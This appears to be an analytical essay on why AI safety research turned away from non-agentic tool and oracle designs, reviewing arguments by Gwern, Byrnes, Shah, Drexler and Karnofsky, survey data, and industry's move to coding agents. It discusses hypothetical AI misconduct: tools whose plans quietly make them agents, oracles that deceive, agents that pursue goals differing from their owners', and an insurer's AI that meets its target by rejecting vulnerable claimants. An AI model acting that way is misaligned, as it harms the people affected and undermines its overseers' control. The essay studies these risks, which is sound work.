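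One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that goes on forever. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. That is true, but the charity still has to carry out the plan, and it can easily refuse an open request for its bank account. Plans whose effect nobody notices are more worrying. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool a little more like an agent each time it seems like a good idea, which requires no scheming by the tool. Armstrong said he had shown his point only for a toy example, and that finding out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

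### Gwern's economic argument

By 2016, several writers had said that agents would be more useful than tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern developed this claim and added that agents would be more intelligent. Gwern has since revised the essay, adding examples from after 2016.

The economic half starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a process gets when one of its steps speeds up:

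speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the total time that the step takes, and s is how many times faster the step becomes. Suppose an AI takes 9 minutes to assess an insurance claim, and a person then takes 9 minutes to check the result. The check takes half the total time, so f = 0.5. Removing the person is like making s infinite, which makes f/s zero. The process then runs 1/0.5 = 2 times as fast, which is the largest speedup the insurer can get from dropping the check.

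Now suppose a better AI assesses the claim in 1 minute. The person's check now takes 9 of the 10 minutes, so f = 0.9, and removing the person makes the process 1/0.1 = 10 times as fast. The person works at the same speed as before, but the gain from removing them has grown from twofold to tenfold. Even a faster AI could not bring the original 18-minute process below 9 minutes while the person stays. Gwern applies this reasoning to a trading firm, which could not compete at half the speed of its rivals.

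The argument is strong where speed decides who wins and the person takes up much of the time, but it can be very weak elsewhere. One of Gwern's own examples of a tool is a program that predicts which chemicals will make useful drugs, while doctors run the trials. If people spend two weeks checking the program's suggestions in a ten-year development process, their share of the time, f, is about 0.004. Removing that check would speed up the process by less than half a percent. Grace made a similar point about genies in *Superintelligence 15*: checking in with the AI once a day might barely slow it down, while having to understand each of its internal decisions could make it hopelessly slow.

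Amdahl's law also doesn't account for mistakes. A company that removes the person saves time but misses the errors that person would have caught. Gwern answers that people can become a source of errors themselves. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. Drivers who follow GPS directions may likewise lose the skill to notice a bad route.

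Chess is a favorable case for this argument, though, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning, so a program cannot win in a way its owner would regret. An insurer's program could meet its target by rejecting the claims of people too ill to complain, and a person checking the claims might object to that even if the program is better at arithmetic. Human review is most useful when the owner cannot specify everything that matters.

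Gwern's most general point is that customers want results, such as being at their destination, and directions are only a means to that. A newer example in the essay is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher said in 2019 that this brought YouTube its largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Viewers still choose what to watch, so the system still looks like a tool that makes suggestions, but its training now rewards it for its effect on people. The example suggests that competition can remove the safety of a tool even when nobody gives it new powers to act.

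Gwern allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". Taken literally, this is a forecast of lasting pressure that people could still resist.

### Gwern's argument about intelligence

The second half of the essay is more original. In it, Gwern argues that a system that can choose its own data, computation and experiments will learn better than one that passively receives them.

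A simple search shows how large the gain can be. A chemist wants to find, to the nearest milligram, the dose between 0 and 1 gram at which a substance starts to kill cells. Picking doses at random takes something like 1,000 tests, most of them wasted on doses whose effect the chemist could already have guessed. A better method is to test half a gram first, then a quarter or three quarters depending on the result, and keep halving the remaining range. Ten tests are then enough, since 2^10 is 1,024. For a margin of error ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

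Gwern finds similar gains at many levels of a neural network:

- While working on an answer, a network can concentrate on the most relevant part of the input and spend longer on hard cases.
- During training, it can pick the examples from which it will learn most. A network with 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat would do well to ask for more cats.
- Networks can help to design other networks, including how many layers they have and how fast they learn.
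- A system that acts can discover things that no existing data would have shown it. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and only became superhuman by playing against itself.

The last of these can matter a great deal, for example when a robot arm is learning to pick things up. A record of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, because a grip requires a long series of precise movements. A system that studied only this record could not learn to pick anything up. A system that controls the arm can try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it. Gwern admits that such methods are harder to build, need more computing power and sometimes use more data, but expects them to outperform passive ones as tasks become more difficult.

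Much of this fits inside a tool as Karnofsky defined it. A translation network that selects which words of a sentence to focus on still only displays a translation. AlphaGo's games against itself took place inside a computer. Even the chemist's search could be done with a tool that displays "test half a gram next" and leaves the chemist to run the test. Karnofsky proposed this in 2012, writing that a tool could report what further data it needed and why. The tool would learn as much from each test as an agent would, but it would have to wait for the chemist to run it.

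When the useful actions are experiments in the world, an agent's advantage in intelligence becomes largely an advantage in speed, and Amdahl's law applies again. Waiting for permission hardly matters for ten tests, but nobody would wait for it before each of ten million attempts to grip a cup. Gwern's evidence is convincing about the value of choosing what to compute and what to learn from, but much less so about whether a system has to act in the world without permission to get most of that value.

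But these techniques may not be harmless inside a tool. A network that plans its own search is closer to the software Bostrom worried about. A designer who adopts all of these techniques to compete with agents might end up with a system that is no longer really a tool.

### Whether an agent can always match a tool

Gwern also offers a short proof, which the essay itself calls trivial. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate. Everything that a tool can do is therefore also open to an agent. If T is the set of ways in which a tool can behave, A is the set for an agent, and V measures performance, then

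T is part of A, so the highest V in A ≥ the highest V in T

The mathematics is correct, because adding options cannot make the best available option worse. But an agent can still choose badly, and the proof compares only the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern acknowledges part of this, and assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and enough time for the benefits of its experiments to outweigh the losses. Those are strong assumptions in some settings. A tool that only advises a power grid's operators never has to learn when to stop acting, but an agent in charge of the grid might have to cause a blackout to learn that it should leave a certain switch alone.

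The proof also doesn't specify whose idea of performance V represents. If an agent pursues something slightly different from what its owner wants, its extra options give it more ways to do harm. Being able to behave like a tool does little to make the agent safe if it chooses not to.

Some invented figures show what this omits. A company can earn $100 million a year with a tool or $120 million with an agent. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that the agent causes $5 billion of damage, and for simplicity the tool never does. The expected value of the agent is

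120 − 0.01 × 5,000 = $70 million

which is less than the tool brings in. But suppose the company would go bankrupt after paying the first $500 million, and other people would bear the rest. For the company, the agent is now worth

120 − 0.01 × 500 = $115 million

and it will choose the agent. The proof therefore fails as a demonstration that agents are better for everyone, while the prediction that companies will choose them may still come true. Whether companies do choose them then depends partly on who pays for accidents, which is something that laws can change.

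### Whether "agents will win" means "do not study tools"

Gwern concludes that confining AI to the role of a tool is not an effective solution to the risk, but gives researchers no advice about what to work on. The conclusion justifies a decision not to study tools only if a researcher also assumes that safe tools would be of no use in the years before agents replaced them, that nothing learned from tools would help make agents safe, and that no law or agreement could restrict agents.

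Steven Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, questioned all of these assumptions. He took it as given that the technical problem of making an oracle safe and honest had been solved. He said in the comments that he was answering the view that "we shouldn't even bother" with that problem because oracles are uncompetitive. He had presumably met this view, so by 2019 at least some people seem to have drawn a conclusion from arguments like Gwern's that Gwern had not stated.

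His first reply was that if an oracle is not powerful enough, people can ask it how to design a better one and make the changes themselves. They can also ask it how to build a safe agent. Bostrom had suggested something similar in *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing-list post apparently from 2005. He thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask an oracle a few wise questions first than to build a friendly agent straight away.

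Byrnes's second reply was that every safe design faces competition from a less safe one. An agent that must keep its impact on the world small will get less done than one without that limit, so someone will always have a reason to remove the limit. People will have to agree to stop somewhere and might as well stop at oracles, which could already bring many of the benefits of advanced AI.

Byrnes then argued that such an agreement would be easier to keep for oracles than for agents. A rogue employee could probably turn a restrained agent into an unrestrained one by switching off a few checks. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work, although he conceded that the barrier might not be very high. His fourth reply was that an outside auditor has some chance of verifying that a system only puts pixels on a screen. Verifying that an agent's impact is low enough would be much harder,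 since people would first have to agree on what "low enough" means.

Byrnes's fifth reply, which he took from Paul Christiano, was that a solution may only need to last until AI has made all current thinking about the problem obsolete. He called this a cop-out but saw some truth in it.

Sotala objected in the comments that a rule can be clear on paper and make little difference in practice, because the people officially in charge may simply approve whatever the system recommends. He also doubted that governments could enforce the line, because a company that has profited from one upgrade after another will insist that the next one is still ordinary software, especially if a competitor is about to make the same upgrade. Byrnes accepted that if every form of coordination is impossible, it makes no difference which form is easier. When Byrnes asked what he would do instead, Sotala said he had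 no idea what the best approach was and preferred that people pursue many kinds of basic safety research, which gives little reason to leave oracles out.

Another commenter disputed the assumption that a safe oracle was possible. This person had originally wanted the idea to work, but found that it failed when they tried to describe an oracle at the level of algorithms. They also believed that the only stable outcome was a single system in control of the world, and that any arrangement of people with oracles would be temporary. The commenter thus made both the argument about hidden danger and the argument about competition, but said they had lost faith in oracles because of the difficulty of designing one.

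Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, has complained that people confuse two arguments. They first claim that safe non-agentic AI is difficult to build, then retreat to the easier claim that somebody else will build agents. He suggests that if only the second claim is true, an excellent plan would be to build a safe oracle and ask it how to deal with other people's agents. He regards Gwern's essay as a central example of the second claim.

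A safe oracle can give this help only if it arrives early enough. If agents are six years away and a safe oracle is eight years away, more researchers might close the gap, and the forecast that agents are coming would be a reason to hurry. If the oracle is forty years away, a researcher would probably do better to work on something else. None of the essays estimates this gap, although the choice of what to study depends heavily on it.

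The table below sorts the main texts by what they imply about whether to work on non-agentic designs, regardless of how readers interpreted them. Bostrom's chapter discouraged such work, but only on tools, and Gwern's essay discouraged it only by implication.

| Text | Hidden danger | Outcompeted by agents | Converted into agents | Research on non-agentic designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2012 | Doubts it | Proposes security measures in reply | Not a main concern | Encouraged |
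| Yudkowsky, 2012 | Main argument | Brief mention | Not argued | Permitted, at low priority |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by their owners | Encouraged as a stepping stone |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Main argument | Partly | Yes, during a powerful search | Discouraged for tools, permitted for oracles |
| Armstrong, 2014 | Partly | Not argued | Main argument | Permitted |
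| Gwern, 2016 | Brief review | Main argument | Partly | Discouraged by implication |
| Byrnes, 2019 | Accepts it as an open problem | Argues against it as a reason to stop | Expects some technical barrier | Encouraged |

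## What researchers and funders say moved them

Few people have explained publicly why they chose not to work on non-agentic designs. Two researchers blame the habit of picturing advanced AI as a goal-directed agent. Karnofsky, who went on to lead the largest funder of AI safety, says he was influenced by the reactions of machine-learning researchers and the rise of deep learning. A few people trace their views about agents to Gwern's essay, but none describes giving up a tool AI project because of it.

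### Shah's unnoticed assumption

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, gives the clearest account in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). When he entered the field, he thought the problem was to give an AI the right utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. He therefore worked on inferring people's values from their behavior, even though they might have unknown biases and existing proofs showed that the task was impossible in general.

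Shah thinks he made this choice because the writers he read on AI risk assumed that a superintelligent AI would pursue some long-term goal. They seldom stated this assumption, so it was hard to question. He had trouble imagining any other way to think about the problem, and guesses that some other people did too.

A mathematical argument made the assumption easier to accept. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a cent each time he swaps a drink for one he prefers. A trader can lead him around this circle forever and take three cents on each lap. Theorists use such examples to argue that anyone with preferences should choose the action a with the highest expected utility:

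EU(a) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome, given a) × U(outcome)

P is the probability of an outcome and U is its score. Nobody should be able to cheat a superintelligent AI in this way, so it seems the AI must be maximizing something. Shah replies that the argument applies only to a system that already has preferences. A translation program has no preference among drinks for the trader to exploit, and making the program more intelligent would not give it one.

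Shah's testimony supports the idea that the agent framing caused the neglect. He doesn't name the essays against tool AI as an influence, though he accepts part of their economic case. He thinks a superintelligent AI would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are efficient. That view is close to the instability argument, but he concludes from it that researchers should look for alternatives that are also efficient.

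Shah's distinction also differs slightly from the one between tools and agents. The alternatives he lists include Drexler's services and an AI that carries out spoken orders, interpreting them with common sense. The second acts in the world, so it isn't a tool. If more researchers had questioned the assumption as Shah did, some would probably have worked on obedient agents.

Shah gave up the assumption after hearing several good ideas that did not fit it, and his readers then suggested more. One commenter proposed an oracle that searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and reports its best guess, without considering the effects of its answer. It could not plan to deceive anyone, because deception requires predicting the effect of one's words. The commenter said that how to build it was still an open question.

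### Wei Dai's reply

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked whether Shah was more hopeful about systems without goals than about systems with them, or equally pessimistic about both. Wei Dai was about equally pessimistic, believing that goal-directed agents had advantages that would be hard to reproduce in systems without goals.

One advantage was that researchers had already developed mathematics for describing goal-directed agents, and might one day use it to prove that a particular agent was safe. A theory of corrigible systems, which let people correct them, would have to start from scratch, and Wei Dai was not sure that such a theory could exist. Another advantage was that agents are economically efficient "for free". Anyone designing an alternative has to make it both safe and efficient, and competition may push the result back toward an agent. Finally,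 most alternatives leave people in charge, and people can be manipulated, fail to cooperate or turn out to be untrustworthy.

Only the point about efficiency resembles the instability argument. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and he hoped to convince potential builders of this. He still called the efficiency point a significant reason to change his estimate. He was less impressed by the point about people, because an agent's goal also has to come from people and may reflect their faults. He strongly agreed that the lack of theory was the biggest drawback of trying to build systems without goals.

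Wei Dai noted that equal pessimism would still justify looking into systems without goals, so he was not arguing against the research. The exchange suggests how the neglect could have sustained itself. Researchers have more theory about agents partly because they have spent more time studying them. A newcomer who wants to prove something will find more to build on there, and each new proof widens the gap. The effects of an early preference for agents could therefore outlast the belief that advanced AI had to be an agent.

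### Drexler and the replies to him

In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler explained why he thought people had assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. When people first thought about advanced AI, they had no such systems to look at, so they started from the intelligent beings they knew, humans. They stripped away most of the human details and were left with a rational agent that pursues its goals. By 2018 researchers had real systems to examine, and many, such as translation programs, simply performed a task.

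Drexler also mentioned "some fairly serious procrastination" as a cause of delay. He had discussed AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee, and Minsky told him to write up his ideas. He did so nearly three decades later. For most of that time, no one had written an essay against tool AI that could have discouraged him.

He had already given much the same talk at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. From then on, at least some researchers at these places knew of an alternative to the single agent, so if they kept concentrating on agents, they must have had a reason other than not knowing of an alternative.

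Looking back on his report in 2023, Drexler complained that people had given too much weight to the idea of superintelligence as a single agent, and that this had "skewed the balance of alignment research". He still knew of no persuasive argument that such an agent would be more valuable or safer than a collection of services. He wrote that intellectual inertia, institutional inertia, a tendency to imagine AI as humanlike and the wish for bragging rights were poor justifications for taking the risk.

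A LessWrong commenter replied that he had left out the biggest reason to discuss single agents, that people would build them for their economic and later military and political power. The commenter and some others wanted safe "guardian" agents that could react as fast as dangerous ones. A collection of services that needs a person's approval would be slower.

Another reader objected that armies test weapons before accepting them, and that a system that keeps modifying itself would fail because the army could not know it was getting the system it had tested. The first commenter answered that an opponent who automates a little more gains an advantage, so each side needs to be able to automate everything. In the commercial version of the argument, an owner could tell an agent to earn money however it could, with hardly any supervision. A set of services might do as much for the productive economy,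 but it would not give that option to someone who only wants a larger bank balance.

These replies are good evidence of why some people considered agents important in 2023, when companies were selling language models and trying to turn them into agents. They are weaker evidence of how the focus on agents began, because Omohundro and Yudkowsky were already writing about advanced AI as something with goals in 2008, when nobody could buy a general-purpose agent. Economic expectations may have sustained the focus after the original reason for it had weakened. By 2023, Drexler had moved some way toward his critics. He wrote that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them even though services had reduced their value.

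### People who credit Gwern's essay

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasting AI progress, gave the strongest acknowledgment of Gwern's essay. In *Agency*, a series of LessWrong posts on why agents are powerful, he wrote that the essay had inspired his views "more than anything else" (Kokotajlo, 2021). One of these views was that human-level agents would beat people using tools in every important competition, including those for money, power and knowledge.

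Kokotajlo had also read people who disagreed, including Joe Carlsmith and Drexler. Carlsmith put a 20% probability on agents not being powerful enough, compared with other systems, to give anyone a reason to build them. Kokotajlo thought Drexler's report implied a much higher figure. So the essay seems to have been unusually persuasive to someone who knew the alternatives. But Kokotajlo attributes his beliefs about which systems will win to it, and does not mention any research on tools that he would otherwise have done.

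*AGI isn't just a technology*, another LessWrong post, comes closer to a decision about what to focus on. The writer wants people who discuss AI risk to distinguish an AI that plans to kill someone from one that kills by accident or through misuse. The writer admits that this only makes sense if fully agentic AI is likely soon, and believes it is, partly because of Gwern's arguments. Gwern's forecast clearly supports the writer's decision to concentrate on agents, but it is harder to tell whether it caused that decision, since people also agree with essays that express opinions they already held.

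The July 2024 post *LLMs as a planning overhang* contains the missing step from "people will build agents" to "work on tools is less useful". The writer worries that improving tools, perhaps by understanding their internals, also makes them more useful to the dangerous agents that will later use them. Safety research would then be worth much more if it applied directly to those agents. The writer also raises the possibility of speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools, so that the first dangerous agents would have weaker tools available. This reasoning depends on a version of the instability argument based on researchers' enthusiasm for building things rather than on the market.

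Other people accepted the forecast without turning against the research. Byrnes knew both Yudkowsky's argument and Gwern's when he defended work on oracles in 2019. A LessWrong commenter wrote that tools tend to become agents. When someone objected that this was hardly a case against studying tools, the commenter agreed and denied having meant it that way. The commenter saw the forecast as a reason to want good tools inside agents, having said in the original comment that an agent built around a language model that merely predicts text would be easier to align than any other realistic kind.

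### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky's account is especially useful because he proposed tool AI in 2012 and later helped decide which safety research got money. On 6 September 2016 he explained his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy. The post linked to a longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

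In the longer account, Karnofsky recalls that supporters of the Singularity Institute never gave him a good explanation of why advanced AI was likely to consist of agents. Friends who worked in technical fields outside the community often found the idea of AI as a tool intuitive. He began to suspect that so few experts supported the Institute because they might also expect advanced AI to be a tool, and hadn't bothered to say so.

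Karnofsky had expected people in AI and machine learning to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Instead, it attracted a lot of positive attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem with giving AI the right values. None of the AI researchers whose reactions he saw used an argument like his distinction between tools and agents. This made him doubt that the distinction explained the experts' lack of interest, or that it mattered at all.

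Invented numbers show how much he might reasonably have learned from their silence. Suppose he had given his explanation a 50% chance of being right. If it was right, there was a 20% chance that no researcher would mention the distinction, and if it was wrong, a 90% chance. After hearing nobody mention it, he should have reduced the probability to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

This is a sensible way to judge whether experts had the distinction in mind, but a much weaker way to judge whether tools would be safer. Karnofsky also concluded that most AI researchers had no concrete reasons for dismissing the risk and had not thought much about it. If so, they could easily have missed a good argument for tools too. They may also have had little need for the word "tool" because nearly everything they built was one.

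His other reason was technical. As he learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, he came to think that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He also saw that these methods made it extremely hard to understand how a system reached its results, a serious problem for the kind of tool he had proposed. Suppose a network learns to run a warehouse by trying out decisions and being rewarded for each order shipped on time. Its owner could display each decision and let a manager decide whether to carry it out. But the network would not automatically produce the explanation, likely consequences and alternatives that Karnofsky wanted the tool to display, so the manager would have little basis for rejecting a decision.

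Yudkowsky warned Karnofsky in 2012 that plans would be hard to explain. Karnofsky writes that he had recognized both possibilities earlier but felt they were unlikely, and he links them to a comment in the discussion of Yudkowsky's reply. Yudkowsky's argument may therefore have prepared him to draw a particular lesson from deep learning, but he says the excitement about the technology changed his mind.

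Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* can't have changed Karnofsky's view, because it appeared in 2016 and he places the change between 2012 and early 2015. The essay describes tool AI as even less stable than people had "previously argued", and Karnofsky had heard some of those earlier arguments. But when he lists what changed his view, he doesn't mention that agents might outcompete tools. He also writes that the tool approach still had some potential, and that he only saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

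The critics of tool AI may have influenced him indirectly. As he came to respect the effective altruism community, he became more inclined to assume that its members had thought through their arguments. He could think of nobody who had clearly considered the risks of advanced AI more than Bostrom or the relevant staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were also among the best-known critics of tool AI, so his general trust in them could have extended to their views on it, even if no single essay persuaded him.

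His opinion mattered because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a lot of weight to the judgment of individual leaders. Karnofsky writes that his change from skeptic to advocate was a major factor in its decision to support work on AI risk. But this makes the effect on tool research hard to work out, because the change that lowered his hopes for tools also made much more money available for AI safety. The amount going to tools is

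T = B × s

where B is the whole safety budget and s is the share that goes to tools. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a skeptical Karnofsky would have spent $2 million a year on AI safety with 20% for tools, which comes to $400,000. If he instead spent $50 million with 2% for tools, they would get $1 million. Their share would have fallen by nine tenths, yet researchers on tools would have two and a half times as much money.

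### What surveys reveal about priorities

Surveys can reach many more people than the few who write about changing their minds. In the most detailed recent one, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 specialists rated parts of a list of 105 research areas in 20 categories between December 2024 and March 2025. They scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance (how much solving it would reduce the risk of severe harm) and for tractability (how much progress $10 million could bring in two years). An area's "promise" is the product of its two average scores.

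Two categories concern agents, one covering single agents based on language models and the other groups of agents. Together they contain 10 of the 105 areas. Monitoring language-model agents ranked fourth overall, scoring 19.7 (4.67 × 4.22) out of a possible 25. No category concerns non-agentic designs. The nearest area is building AI systems whose safety people can verify, and its description includes "Bayesian oracles", which estimate probabilities, as one example. Debate and eliciting latent knowledge each have their own area. The specialists rated eliciting latent knowledge as highly important but did not expect $10 million to achieve much in two years.

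That last result fits the view that difficulty kept people away, at least from one neighboring topic. But the method puts any long project at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, and a new kind of oracle would probably need more than two years. A single rating can also change the rankings. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third place.

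The way O'Brien and colleagues found their specialists could also hide a neglected topic. They took most of the areas from earlier reviews, largely about language models, and then invited people who had written typical papers in each area. Researchers whose subject was missing from the list were less likely to be invited. The specialists who answered suggested 16 further areas, so the list was incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues also did not ask them why they worked on one topic rather than another.

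*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (February 2026) is even less specific, and its published results contain no question about tools or oracles. It covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk. Respondents could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy were much more popular choices. The respondents may have thought that technical research already had a larger share of the money and staff. One commenter estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about such risks, and another wanted the organizers to invite the strongest critics from each school of thought.

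The organizers of an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 added a separate report on managing the risks of agents, with advice from the leading developers. They write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that they did so because using AI as agents had become a major focus of industry over the past year. This is direct evidence that companies' plans can affect what safety researchers discuss. But agents were already on sale by then, so this evidence cannot explain why so few people worked on oracles ten years earlier.

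### How far to trust the testimony

Most people who were discouraged from working on oracles have no reason to write about it. Suppose 100 students considered the work in 2017. Ten went ahead, 30 chose other safety topics and 60 went into different fields. The ten might write papers, and a few of the 30 might later describe their change of mind on LessWrong. A student who read Gwern's essay, decided that oracles were hopeless and took a job in a bank would probably never mention it. If most of the discouraged students were among the 60, the essay could have had a large effect that almost nobody wrote about.

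Funders often publish their reasons for making a grant but seldom explain why they turned down an application. If a grantmaker rejected a proposal for an oracle because companies would prefer agents, perhaps only the applicant would learn of it. Some researchers would have expected a rejection and never applied.

The agent framing is hard to detect for a different reason. Shah could describe the assumption only after he had noticed it, and people who still hold it without noticing cannot report that it shaped their work. An essay has a title that people can remember and cite, so when asked to explain their views, they may name an essay too readily and forget an assumption they picked up over years of reading. Few people name the essays even so, which is modest evidence against the essays being the main cause.

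Shah and Drexler also had a reason to emphasize the framing, because both were recommending other ways to think about AI, and Drexler was defending his own report. Their accounts may still be true, and Shah's is more convincing because he describes his own mistake. But each account is better evidence of its author's thinking than of the rest of the field's.

These accounts also depend on memory, which can be wrong. In 2016, Karnofsky described opinions he had held as early as 2007, and he repeatedly notes that he is relying on his recollection. He links to things he wrote at the time, so readers can check part of his account. Kokotajlo had no such record when he listed Gwern's essay as "Why You Shouldn't Be a Tool". He noticed that the essay now had a different title and wondered whether he had imagined the old one. Someone then found that a copy from August 2017 already had the current title.

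## What drove companies to build agents

The researchers who founded the leading AI laboratories had made agents their goal before the dispute over tool AI began. By August 2026 customers were paying for one coding agent at a rate of about $15 billion a year. Given these research aims and this demand, industry would probably have neglected non-agentic designs whatever the safety community wrote. These factors explain less about the safety community's own focus on agents, which began long before anyone could buy one.

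### Agents in AI research before the dispute

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter worked at research institutes in Switzerland and Australia, and had no product to sell, when they proposed a definition of intelligence for any machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared many existing definitions and drew from them the single idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

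In the mathematical version, an agent π and an environment μ take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect. Its intelligence is then

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment μ. An environment that takes 11 bits to describe counts half as much as one that takes 10, so an agent gets most of its score from simple environments.

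Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that something without an objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. They also had to decide how a machine would learn its goal. A built-in goal would limit it to one task, and they thought it too much to assume that a machine would understand an explanation in words. They chose rewards, which people also use to train dogs.

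Their definition covers systems that only predict. In one of their examples, a player wins a dollar for guessing how many heads two coins will show. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. The guesses don't affect the coins, so the player is only forecasting, but it still counts as an agent under the theory. Researchers who thought in these terms had no separate category for tools and no particular reason to keep a predictor from acting.

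AIXI, the ideal agent that Karnofsky later borrowed for his tool proposal, has the highest possible score. Hutter had developed it by extending Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction to agents that act. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) contrasts acting with "just passively pondering upon observations". Researchers in this line of work treated full intelligence as prediction combined with action.

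AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the 2007 definition cannot evaluate real agents directly. Games offered a practical substitute because they have clear rules and a score.

Legg founded the London company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. In December 2013 its researchers published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, about a program that learned seven video games from the pixels on the screen and changes in the score. For each joystick move, a neural network estimated Q, the reward that would eventually follow. Training pushed each estimate toward

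Q(screen, move) = reward now + γ × the highest Q on the next screen

The discount γ is a little below 1. At 0.95, a reward ten moves away counts for about 60% of its full value, so the network can learn moves that are rewarded only later. The program beat earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. DeepMind had built a small version of what Legg and Hutter described, with one learning method, several environments and a reward. Google bought the company a few weeks later.

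OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work without needing a financial return, but it still put much of its early effort into agents. In April 2016 it released Gym, a collection of simulated environments that any researcher could use. A program sends Gym an action and gets back an observation and a reward, which is the loop in the 2007 definition. In December it released Universe, which let an AI operate more than a thousand games, web pages and other programs through a virtual keyboard and mouse.

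Between the two releases, OpenAI published four technical goals. The first was to measure how well an agent could achieve its user's goal in a wide range of environments. This measure is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, except that the user sets the goal. The other three goals were to build a household robot, an agent that understood language and a single agent that could play many games.

### What the dates rule out

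The essays against tool AI did not make agents central to the leading laboratories. Hutter had described AIXI by 2001, and DeepMind was about two years old when Karnofsky published his criticism. OpenAI released Gym several months before Gwern's essay appeared. DeepMind's work also influenced that essay, which used AlphaGo as evidence that agents learn better.

The same dates count against a simple commercial explanation. Nobody was earning much from general-purpose agents in 2010 or 2016, so sales cannot have led DeepMind and OpenAI to choose them. DeepMind's investors may have hoped for large profits eventually, but they could have hoped for the same from a very capable tool. The research tradition explains this period better, though it applies more to a few ambitious laboratories than to AI research as a whole, most of which was still about classifying and predicting things.

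Safety researchers may have taken their picture of advanced AI partly from the same tradition. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about tools in 2012, but both used Hutter's AIXI to make their points. If the agent framing reached the safety community through theories like AIXI, then the laboratories and their critics neglected non-agentic designs partly for the same reason, one that predates the essays against tool AI.

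### From chat to agents, 2024 to 2026

People who used the chatbots of the early 2020s had to carry out the suggestions themselves. A programmer would paste in some code, read the suggested correction, copy it back and see whether it worked. In October 2024 Anthropic began letting its model Claude operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which did the same inside a web browser. Claude Code, which followed in February, opens a project's files, changes them, runs the program and tries again if something fails.

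Claude Code's annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion by June. These figures come from DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), which relies partly on estimates by the data company TickerTrends. Growth then slowed sharply, and annualized revenue was $15.1 billion on 10 August. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reached 20 million weekly users. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies have 70% of the business market for AI coding, which barely existed two years earlier.

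The companies as a whole have grown almost as fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion in July 2026, and to about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

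Nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly how much of its revenue comes from agents. Claude Code accounted for a little over a fifth of the company's annualized revenue in late July. Anthropic also sells access to its models to other businesses, some of which build agents while others build chatbots or document summarizers. The share from agents is therefore probably well above a fifth.

Chatbots were also selling well. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, by You and Bye's calculation, when agents were only just appearing. So companies turned to agents because they expected to earn even more from systems that act, not because tools had failed in the market.

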